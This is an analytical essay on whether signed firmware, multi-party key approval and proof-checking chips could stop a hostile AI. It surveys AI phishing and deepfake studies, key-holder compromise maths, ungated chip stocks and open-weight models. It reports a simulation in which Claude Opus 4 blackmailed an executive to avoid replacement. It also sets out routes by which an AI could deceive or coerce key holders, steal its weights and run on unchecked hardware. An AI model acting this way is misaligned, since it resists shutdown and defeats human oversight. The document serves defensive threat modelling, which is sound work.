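The evidence about AI and coercion comes from simulations. In 2025 Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of trials. The scenario left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But the trials show that a 2025 model could recognise compromising information and use it as a threat.

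People may also help an AI because they believe it is the right thing to do. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and invited a lawyer to speak with it. LaMDA was far weaker than current models, and nobody had designed it to recruit anyone. Lemoine had no signing key, but a key holder with similar beliefs might feel morally obliged to approve a forbidden program.

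### What human recruiters achieve in the chip industry

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account over about a year. During that time a Chinese start-up offered Ding a senior job at roughly $15,000 a month. According to US prosecutors, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, to make it look as if Ding was at work. A US jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

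In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over secrets from TSMC, the company that makes most advanced AI chips. The prosecutors alleged that a former TSMC engineer, by then working for an equipment supplier, had obtained details of TSMC's newest manufacturing process from former colleagues. TSMC had noticed unusual activity through its own monitoring.

The designs in these cases might help an attacker look for flaws but would not unlock a chip. Attackers have also obtained keys. In 2023 extortionists who had broken into the computer maker MSI published private keys used to check the firmware on more than 100 of its products. Manufacturers build the matching information permanently into such machines, so an update cannot simply replace it.

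### Experiments with AI phishing

Phishing emails are meant to make the reader click a link or reveal information. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison between AI and human experts in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing. An AI tool searched the web for each target, wrote a profile and composed an email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

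Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for the AI's emails and 56% for AI emails with some human help. With about 25 people in each group, the three higher figures could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tailored each message. The 2026 journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, reports the same data, so it adds no independent support.

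*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) reports a much larger test on 7,741 staff at a German university.

| Type of email | Number sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, written by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personal, written by a researcher | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |

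Here the human did more than twice as well as the AI. The researcher, a phishing specialist, spent seven minutes on each email, while each AI email cost about three cents. Surprisingly, the AI did worst against people with the most public information. About 6% of them clicked, compared with more than 12% of the others. The AI seems to have made poor use of longer profiles.

BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, from the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, argues that real click rates would probably be higher. The university had warned its staff to expect a phishing exercise, and the researchers used small AI models that ran on their own machines. But the university also let every email through its spam filter, which a real attacker could not count on. Neither study used AI close to the current frontier, so the best systems of late 2026 may do considerably better.

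If 50 employees each receive a phishing email and each independently has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. A signing system should therefore stay secure when an attacker controls an ordinary employee's computer.

### Voices and faces

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Sounds Vishy*, built a system that makes scam phone calls without a human operator. They asked 240 people to play employees who knew some of a fictional company's secrets. The AI caller extracted sensitive information from 52% of them, including 77% of those who had received no warning and 33% of those who had received the strongest warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16. The participants were not protecting a real employer, so these rates do not carry over to a workplace, but the effect of the warnings is encouraging.

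In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,100 US adults, who heard or read scam calls. Up to 36% said they would or might comply, according to a summary of the results, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not participants thought it was an AI. Teaching key holders to recognise artificial voices may therefore achieve little.

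Insiders would probably be bad at telling AI voices from human ones. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard 16 short clips and identified them correctly only 37.5% of the time. Most listeners mistook five of the eight human recordings for AI. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people who judge by voice will also turn away genuine colleagues.

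There is some evidence from real workplaces. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Warn AI Can Clone Voices Within Minutes* describes tests in which the security company NCC Group imitated specific people's voices during live calls and got employees to disclose confidential information. In IBM's *Scam (increasingly) likely*, a professional who tests companies' security by telephone recalls competing against an AI caller at the hacker conference DEF CON and expecting to win easily. The AI changed its tactics and voice from call to call and did very well. By August 2026, JPMorganChase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* was citing reports of more attacks that use cloned voices to persuade employees to give access to internal systems.

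The best-known deepfake fraud took place in 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering company. An employee received a message about a secret transaction and suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million. The same year, a Ferrari executive received a call from someone convincingly imitating the chief executive's voice. When the executive asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended, the caller hung up.

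AI can also help an attacker become an insider. In 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 held four video interviews and a background check, then hired a software engineer who was actually a North Korean using a stolen identity and a photograph altered with AI. The company noticed only when the engineer's work laptop began loading malicious software. An expert-level AI could apply for remote firmware jobs in much the same way, and an AI that a chip maker already uses to write firmware would already have an insider's access.

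### From a click to a signature

Getting someone to click a link is much easier than getting a key holder to misuse a guarded key. The people in these experiments had little to lose and decided alone, often within seconds. A key holder knows the key is valuable, follows a set procedure and could go to prison for misusing it. After a click, an attacker would still have to take over the person's account, reach the signing system and obtain a signature before anyone noticed. A 10% click rate might therefore mean a far smaller chance of getting a signature.

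The experiments also leave out some of an attacker's advantages. The German researcher spent seven minutes on each target, but an attacker could study one key holder for a year and keep trying after early failures. No published experiment measures how often people in such jobs give in to a long, well-funded attempt by an AI.

Organisations can make the last steps harder by keeping the key in a hardware security module, a sealed device that signs messages without releasing the key. Petrie recommends certified modules and strict control over who can enter the room. Someone who steals a password may still be able to request signatures but cannot take the key, so the defenders can end the attack by closing the account.

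A stolen key is also less useful if its owner replaces it regularly (known as rotation). In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. A US government review board found that the key dated from 2016 and that Microsoft had stopped replacing keys of that type in 2021, after manual replacement contributed to an outage. Microsoft has never established how the hackers got the key.

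Rotating keys is harder for AI chips if the public key is part of the circuit, as in Petrie's main design. Using a different key for each batch of chips would still limit the damage from a theft, but only if different people hold the keys, because keys stored together could be stolen together.

### Requiring three of five key holders

Petrie and Aarne propose that updates should need approval from *k* of *n* parties. Suppose that a rule change needs signatures from three of five key holders, and that an attacker has a probability *p* of compromising each of them, independently of the others. The chance of compromising at least three is:

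10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The last column of the table below adds a 10% chance that a single event compromises all five at once.

| Chance of compromising each holder | A single holder can approve | Three of five, independent | Three of five, with a 10% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 16% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 55% |

When *p*, the chance of compromising any one key holder, is 0.05, the three-of-five rule makes an attack more than 40 times less likely to succeed than it would be against a single key holder. At 0.3 the rule only roughly halves the risk, and at 0.5 it gives no benefit. Above 0.5, an attacker is more likely to compromise three of the five than one particular person.

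For careful key holders, the shared failure makes the risk twice as high as with a single holder. A 10% chance seems plausible, because thieves have twice defeated rules of this kind by finding something the key holders had in common.

In 2022 the Ronin network, which handled payments for an online game, required five of nine keys to approve a withdrawal. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, controlled four and could still sign for a fifth holder because nobody had cancelled a temporary arrangement. Hackers who got in through one Sky Mavis employee took more than $600 million, and nobody noticed for six days.

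In 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, where several people had to approve large transfers. The hackers had broken into the company that supplied the approval software and changed what the signers saw on their screens, so each signer approved what looked like a routine transfer. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

Key holders for AI chips should therefore work for different organisations, ideally in different countries, and check each update with their own equipment. But a firmware update may be too long for anyone to read, and all five could easily end up asking the same AI model to review it. If that model misrepresents the update to get it approved, all five could be misled at once, as Bybit's signers were.

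Compromises also build up over time. If *p* is 0.05 per year and the attacker keeps every key obtained, the chance of having at least three after five years is about 8%. If the holders replace all the keys each year, so the attacker has to start again, the chance of success within the five years is about 0.6%. New keys don't protect against a holder who has accepted a bribe, so the organisations would also have to replace the holders from time to time.

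Requiring more signatures lets fewer people block an update. With *p* at 0.3, requiring all five signatures would reduce the chance of a wrongful approval to 0.2%, but an attacker who wanted to stop a security fix would need to win over only one holder and would have an 83% chance of doing so. Lost keys are also a danger. Petrie warns that if someone destroyed every licensing key, the chips would stop working permanently, and therefore recommends encrypted backups in several places, although each backup gives an attacker another target.

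Petrie and Aarne suggest setting different approval thresholds for different decisions. A small change within fixed limits might need a simple majority, while replacing the whole system might need a larger one. They would also allow an update to change who can approve later updates, which is useful when an organisation closes or a key holder turns out to be corrupt. But this would let an attacker who won a single vote take control permanently, so changes to the list of key holders should need at least as many signatures as any other change.

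### Inspection and whistleblowing

A person who turns down a bribe can report it, which makes approaching several key holders risky. Suppose again that each of the five has a 0.3 chance of accepting, and that the attacker approaches them one at a time. If nobody reports anything, the attacker has a 16% chance of bribing at least three. If everyone who refuses reports the offer and the report ends the attack, the first three people approached all have to accept, and the chance of that is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

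Defenders can encourage key holders to report attempted bribes by paying for reports and by occasionally making fake offers, so that a key holder never knows whether an offer is a test. These measures work less well against deception, because someone who has been fooled does not know there is anything to report. A compulsory delay between approving a change and installing it would give that person, and everyone else, time to notice the deception.

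Key holders could also approve updates in secret. Petrie and Aarne point out that a party can easily prove that it signed an update, by showing the signature, but would struggle to prove that it never signed one. If chips accepted only updates that appeared in a public log, outsiders would have a chance to spot an unannounced signature.

The equivalent safeguards for technicians are working in pairs and under cameras, which data centres usually have already. Petrie and Aarne expect random inspections to limit a cheating company to tampering that is hard to see, or to a few chips that it could plausibly report as lost. An organisation can guard against bribed inspectors by assigning them to sites at the last minute and sending people from rival companies or countries together, so that bribing one inspector is not enough.

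### Omohundro's answer: people define the loop

Supporters of proof-checking hardware also worry about insiders. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that giving a small group of people too much power makes those people targets, and they don't want AI to hold that power either. Omohundro rejects the common proposal to keep "humans in the loop", in which a person approves an AI's actions. Omohundro argues that people think too slowly and take in too little information to control a complex AI, and that the AI could manipulate, blackmail, bribe or coerce them.

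In Omohundro's alternative, "Humans-Define-the-Loop", people write the rules in advance and a proof check replaces a person's approval. A night-shift supervisor at a DNA laboratory could not approve a forbidden sequence, whatever bribe an AI offered, because the machine would have no override.

This would remove the people who are probably easiest to exploit, those who make many quick decisions under pressure. But others would remain:

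- **Rule writers.** Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of specifications, with help from AI. Omohundro suggests that bodies such as NIST, the US standards agency, could write standard contracts for many users.
- **Voters under a meta-contract.** Someone has to approve changes to the rules, and so needs a key or some other way to prove who they are.
- **People who make, repair and inspect the devices.** A rule written in advance does not stop a technician from opening a casing.

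A rule writer's mistake can affect every device, while a supervisor's affects one action. But rule writers can take months over a decision and publish drafts for others to attack. There are fewer rule writers than supervisors, and each is a more valuable target who is harder to rush. Persuading them that a rule should change, without deceiving them about what they are signing, is a separate problem.

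This arrangement is hardest to maintain in an emergency. If someone discovers a serious flaw, the defenders need to install a fix within hours, and an attacker could fake an emergency to get a malicious update installed. One compromise is to let a small group tighten the rules immediately but require a long delay and more signatures to relax them. An attacker who took control of the small group could shut machines down, which might do great damage in a hospital or a power station, but could not use the emergency procedure to allow a forbidden program to run. The device would need a precise definition of "tighten", which is easy for simple rules such as a limit on computing power. A firmware update would require a proof that the new version permits nothing that the old one blocked.

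### How capable an AI must be to get past insiders

| Arrangement | Lowest level likely to defeat it |
|---|---|
| One person can approve changes from an ordinary computer | Current frontier AI |
| Several people must approve, but they share an employer or the same software | Expert-level AI |
| Independent organisations, keys in hardware modules, separate checking equipment, delays and rewards for reporting | Organisation-scale AI, with no certainty of success |

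Frontier AI can already do most of the work of attacking a single key holder, including researching the target, imitating a colleague and searching for software flaws. It might fail against any particular person, but a designer should not rely on that.

The estimate for the middle row is based largely on the Ronin and Bybit thefts. A few copies of an expert-level AI might be enough to do the same, even though North Korea's hackers are a state programme, which would suggest organisation-scale AI. In each case the hackers got in through a single company and did most of the work remotely.

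Organisation-scale AI could spend years cultivating all five key holders in the strongest arrangement, using hundreds of false identities, at much lower cost than an intelligence service. It would still have to wait for them to trust it, and each approach could expose the attack. If good procedures keep *p* near 0.05, the attack will probably fail, and defenders can reduce the risk further by adding key holders.

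An AI that was superhuman at persuasion could raise *p* above 0.5. Under majority rule, adding independent key holders would then weaken the system. Nobody knows whether such persuasion would work against trained people who expect it, and no proof can rule it out, because nobody has a formal model of how a key holder behaves.

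## Computers that were built without a checker

An AI that can't win over any key holder may not need one, because it can run on ungated hardware, which runs programs without a proof, licence or signature. This route takes the least ability, since there is no defence to break. Someone has to get a model's weights, load them onto enough chips and start the program, which is routine work for an engineer.

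For a closed model, the hard step is getting the weights. The developer keeps them on its own servers, so the model would have to steal them before it could run anywhere else. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and nobody can recall the copies. A person could misuse such a model on an ordinary server without having to get past any check. An AI acting alone would also need money and an account in somebody's name.

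### How much ungated hardware there is

The research institute Epoch AI measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100 equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips with the same total computing power. The stock passed 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. It has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Li gives a lower figure of 2.6-fold for the latest year in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. At those rates, the stock would reach 36 to 45 million by December 2026.

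A second source gives a similar figure. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the 60 or so largest sites account for 12 million H100 equivalents, about 27% of the world's total in July. That implies a world total of 44 million, which is probably too high for July because the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

As far as is publicly known, all of this stock is ungated, but a few companies own most of it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. A government could therefore reach most of the stock by regulating these five companies. If the shares have not changed much, all other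 owners together still have more than 10 million H100 equivalents.

### What a strong open model needs

The strongest open-weight model in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. It has 3 trillion weights, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Engineers often compress weights to about 4 bits each, usually with only a small loss of accuracy. The model then takes 1.5 terabytes of memory. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes, so 24 of them, in three ordinary servers, could hold the model with some working space left over.

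Those 24 chips would cost $720,000 to buy at an assumed $30,000 each, or about $1,700 a day to rent at an assumed $3 an hour each. They would draw roughly 16 kilowatts, less than many public car chargers supply. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion parameters and would fit on a single server with eight H100s.

Organisation-scale AI needs more than one copy of a model, but still relatively few chips. If each set of 24 chips can run 50 copies at once, 5,000 copies would need 2,400 chips, worth about $72 million. This is less than 0.01% of the existing stock of chips. Once somebody publishes the weights of an expert-level model, scaling up to organisation-scale AI depends mainly on money.

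The wait for such weights is short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open model's score on an index of AI ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. Most of the earlier flagship releases it lists were two to six months behind when they came out. A Mozilla report put the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated a longer gap for cybersecurity, six to seven months. All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the gap between open models and the most capable models is larger.

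Benchmarks can overstate a model's ability, but people also use these models for real work. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that had earned Anthropic most of its revenue. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test by Epoch AI in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

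### Running, improving and training

Running a model takes the least computing power, and training a new one from scratch takes the most. Improving an existing model takes an amount in between, which varies widely.

| Activity | Ungated chips it takes | Effect of putting a checker in every new chip |
|---|---|---|
| Run a strong open-weight model | 8 to 24 H100s | None while old chips still work |
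| Improve a model that already exists | From a few servers for light retraining to a large data centre for heavy reinforcement learning | Limits only the heaviest work |
| Train a new model on the scale of Grok 4 | About 145,000 H100s for 100 days | Real, but better algorithms erode it |

The last figure is based on the training of Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Assuming that training achieves 40% of that rate, the run would have used about 0.4% of today's stock. If a law put checkers in 99% of a stock of 40 million, the other 400,000 chips could still carry out two such runs at once, but only if their owners could connect them, and chips in different buildings exchange data slowly. A run that size would also draw about 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

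Improving an existing model may be the most worrying of the three, because it can add a lot of ability without training a new model from scratch. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from such later stages. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released about three months earlier.

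Misusing an open model on ungated hardware therefore requires no AI beyond the current frontier, and a person can do it without AI help. Measured against the two conditions for a successful route, it costs under $1 million and takes a few days, and the defenders' response time is unlimited because nobody is trying to stop it.

### How long old chips would stay useful

Petrie and Aarne estimate that gated chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones. They roughly estimate 1 to 4 years for manufacturers to add the new hardware to all leading designs. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on Epoch AI's data, for the previous generation to stop being useful at the frontier. If a manufacturer began serious work in January 2027, displacement would come between about September 2030 and the end of 2034.

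Ansari gives a similar range, with 18 months to 4 years of research and development followed by 4 years of deployment. That estimate is only partial confirmation because it relies on earlier work that Aarne led.

New chips would displace old ones only by shrinking their share of the total stock. If every new chip had a checker from some date on and the stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the old chips would make up 4% of it after 2.7 years and 1% after 3.9. With 2.6-fold growth, the shares at those times would be about 8% and 2%. But the old chips would still exist, and those in good order would compute as fast as before. Their smaller share would matter to an attacker who has to match the frontier, but hardly at all to one who wants to run a dangerous program that already exists.

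The stock of ungated chips also keeps growing until the last one leaves the factory. At 2.6-fold annual growth, a stock of 40 million H100 equivalents would reach about 100 million in one year and 1.8 billion in four, although growth will probably slow well before then. Petrie and Aarne point out that slower growth would make displacement take longer, and growth has already slowed. The computing power of chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023 but has risen only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply, which also gives owners good reason to keep old chips running.

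Old chips fall behind faster at running AI agents than at raw arithmetic. Li found that in one year the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. If that growth continued, a fixed stock of chips would hold less than 2% of the world's capacity for running agents after 2.7 years.

One way to shorten the wait is to fit checkers to chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging a guarantee processor into a spare slot in the server, or replacing the network card with one that does the checking. An owner could disconnect either of these more easily than a checker inside the chip. Fitting checkers to the five largest companies' chips would cover about 71% of the stock, if those companies cooperated.

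The second is a firmware update that makes a chip stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator renews its permission. This is much quicker but relies on whatever security the chip already has. An attacker with physical access can sometimes make the chip accept firmware without the restriction by disturbing its power supply while it checks the firmware's signature. The owner also has to install the update, and the owners the rule is meant to restrict are the most likely to refuse.

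### Smuggling and the security features that Washington wants

Export controls give the best evidence on how people behave when a government restricts chips. The United States began restricting sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in 2022. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Chinese companies obtained them anyway. The companies bought heavily before each new restriction took effect, used subsidiaries that were not on the US list, and bought from resellers who had acquired the chips abroad. The Chinese company Tencent openly named restricted chips in some of its research papers.

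In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That central estimate is close to the number needed for the training run in the table, but the smuggled chips went to many different buyers. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips. Its members allegedly replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of a nonexistent company.

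Ansari notes that the controls rely on officials to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when someone diverts it through a third country, and stop restricted buyers from renting the same computing power online, but give them no means of doing so. Cloud companies could check their customers' identities, but a customer turned away by one company can split the work among several others. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network use with 95% accuracy when the customer isn't trying to hide it, but nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who are.

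US proposals for security features on exported chips mostly concern where a chip is. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location and would make exporters report chips that are diverted. Two months later, the US government's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification. Apart from NVIDIA's own tracking tool, location verification was still a proposal in September 2026, and any bill that has not become law by January 3, 2027 lapses with the current Congress.

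Location checks would help catch smugglers, but they would not reduce the number of chips without a checker, because a chip in its permitted location can still run any program its owner likes. The checks might support stricter rules later, since a regulator who wants to replace old chips first has to know where they are.

A law that required checkers would also change what smugglers trade in. Smugglers now move chips from countries where the chips are legal to countries where they are restricted. Under a gating law, any chip made before the deadline would be worth more because it lacked a checker, and buyers who expected the law would stockpile. They would have up to four years to do so if manufacturers need that long to redesign their chips.

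### Better algorithms shrink the gap

Suppose that governments did collect most of the old chips, and that the rest fell short of what some dangerous training run needs by a factor *F*. If better methods make training *g* times more efficient each year, the computing power required falls by a factor of *gᵗ* after *t* years. The gap closes when *gᵗ* = *F*, so:

*t* = ln *F* / ln *g*

With *F* = 100 and *g* = 3, that takes about 4.2 years. For example, a group with 1,450 H100s and 100 days has about a hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. If efficiency tripled every year, the group could train a model as capable as Grok 4 on the same chips about four years later.

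| Yearly efficiency gain *g* | *F* = 10 | *F* = 100 | *F* = 1,000 | *F* = 100, with research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 3.6 years | 7.2 years | 10.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 1 year |

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives the lowest value of *g*. Patel and Han trained small models using the public methods and public training data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two effects multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. A value near 3 fits Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

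Small experiments probably understate progress at the frontier. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little or not at all in small training runs but much more in large ones. This helps the defenders, because a method that saves a frontier company a great deal may save much less for a group with 1,450 chips. As a result, *g* for ungated machines could be well below the industry's figure. Some methods also need features that older chips lack. Gupta and colleagues mention a compact number format that can make training up to 2.5 times faster, but NVIDIA chips older than the generation launched in 2020 don't support it.

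Restrictions that exist only in software tend not to last. NVIDIA's drivers stopped its gaming chips from exchanging data directly, which made them less useful for AI. In 2024 the start-up Tiny Corp. published modified drivers that removed the limit on one popular chip. Tencent trained a leading open model on chips that NVIDIA had weakened to comply with US rules. Gaming chips could add many millions of machines to the stock of computers without a checker.

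Recent data from OpenAI may point to a much higher *g*. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to this record for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

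Neither number is a value of *g*, because loss also falls when a company uses more chips. Converting one into the other gives odd results. Over a limited range, loss falls roughly in line with the logarithm of effective computing power (operations multiplied by efficiency gains). A slope 7.1 times as steep would then raise the old yearly growth factor to the power 7.1. Growth of 1.5-fold a year would become 18-fold. Threefold growth would become more than 2,000-fold, which is not believable.

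More likely, the earlier period was unusually slow. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem in early 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI had little unseen text to test on and that a change in how its models split up text may have distorted the early figures, but he still thinks the acceleration is probably real. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The data are a good reason to take *g* = 10 seriously for a year or two, but they don't establish that the rate will last.

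### When AI does the research

If AI makes research *s* times faster, each year brings *s* years' worth of progress, so the yearly gain becomes *gˢ* and the gap closes in ln *F* / (*s* ln *g*) years. With *F* = 100 and *g* = 3, doubling the speed of research cuts that time from 4.2 years to 2.1, and a tenfold speed-up cuts it to five months. If research starts at its normal speed and the speed then doubles every year, the gap closes in about two years.

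The best public evidence on *s* is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR saw confidential material. Progress on Anthropic's own capability index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks AI probably caused much of this speedup but found no decisive evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Kwa's *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026) reaches a similar figure from the amount of code Anthropic's staff were adding each day. This was eight times as much as before AI, which under standard economic assumptions implies that coding agents make each researcher more than twice as productive.

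*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the blogger of that name began in 2024, gives a simpler explanation for the 1.9. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and nobody credited AI researchers for that. Anthropic may have had the same one-off gain a year later, in which case *s* could still be close to 1. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks breakthroughs in training algorithms are possible as early as 2027, partly through AI's own discoveries, so this uncertainty may not last long.

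A faster *s* inside a leading company doesn't immediately help someone with a few hundred old chips. That person has to get the discoveries through publication, leaks or theft, or run their own AI researchers, which also need chips for experiments. But open-weight developers have stayed within a few months of the frontier throughout the recent acceleration, which suggests most of the important methods spread quickly.

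### Gating the actions as well as the chips

Supporters of proof-checking hardware would also put checks in DNA synthesisers and drones, so a virus designed on a computer without a checker would still have to be made on a synthesiser that has one. Omohundro accepts that the scheme would be incomplete for years, and considers the period before all AI runs on proven infrastructure the riskiest.

This reply is strong wherever causing harm requires a rare machine. A DNA synthesiser needs a regular supply of specialised chemicals, so suppliers could refuse to serve any machine without a checker. Old synthesisers would then become useless much sooner than old AI chips, which need only electricity. Drones are a harder case, because hobbyists build them from cheap general-purpose parts, and millions without a checker already exist.

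A hostile AI could do much of its work using ordinary computers and the internet, including breaking into computers, committing fraud, blackmailing a key holder and carrying out AI research. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox are an example. The targets would have no checker either, so a checker on new AI chips would protect them only once their owners had replaced or verified the software they run. A bank could require a proof for each large payment, much as the Airlock does for a travel agent, but nobody has a comparable rule for an email that persuades someone.

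Supporters could add that the defenders would have far more computing power and models several months ahead. These advantages help with tasks such as finding and fixing software flaws before attackers do. They help less if users take weeks to install a fix, the delay that GLM 5.3 exploited, or if a single successful attack is enough for a catastrophe.

Omohundro has also suggested networks of sensors that would look for hidden AI projects and provably send no information unless they detected one. Countries might accept these more readily than ordinary inspections. Omohundro admits to not yet understanding how this would work in practice. The sensors would themselves be a kind of proof-checking hardware that nobody has built. Unless they could find 24 chips in an office as well as 145,000 in a data centre, people could still run any model they had already downloaded. The sensors would also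 have to find any factory making new unchecked chips.

The number of AI chips without a checker will peak when the last one is sold, and by then open-weight models will be several years more advanced than today's. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to protect biohazard laboratories before GPUs suits this transition well, because a checker on a laboratory machine works as soon as someone installs it, however many old AI chips remain.

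## Designing and manufacturing new chips

Instead of gathering old chips, an AI could have new ones made without a checker. This would take two very different abilities, designing a chip and manufacturing it, though critics who raise the possibility often treat them as one. A finished design is a computer file, so an AI could in principle produce one without leaving its server. Manufacturing the chip requires some of the most complicated machines in the world, and a handful of companies own most of them.

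Most companies that design AI chips do not make them. NVIDIA, for example, sends its designs to TSMC, a foundry that manufactures chips for other companies. Designing and manufacturing a chip takes six main steps.

| Step | Knowledge | Equipment | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and logic | What the chip should do, and which circuits will do it | Servers and design software | Many companies and universities; Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of the software |
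| Layout | Where every transistor and wire goes, under the factory's rules | The same | The foundry, which shares its rules under secrecy agreements |
| Masks (plates that carry the pattern of each layer) | How to correct the pattern for the way light spreads | Electron-beam writers | Foundries and a few specialist firms |
| Wafer processing | Recipes for more than 1,000 steps, mostly secret | A clean factory with over a thousand machines | TSMC, Samsung and Intel for the most advanced chips |
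| Memory | How to stack memory chips and connect the layers | Separate memory factories | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Packaging | How to join the processor to its memory | Bonding and testing machines | Mostly TSMC, for leading AI chips |

An AI could do the first two steps remotely. For the later steps, it would have to own the equipment or persuade an owner to use it.

### How well AI designs chips

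The first AI tools for chip design did one narrow job. Google introduced AlphaChip in 2020 to decide where to place the large blocks of a circuit that people had already designed. Google has used it for several generations of its own AI chips, but outside researchers dispute whether it does better than good commercial software.

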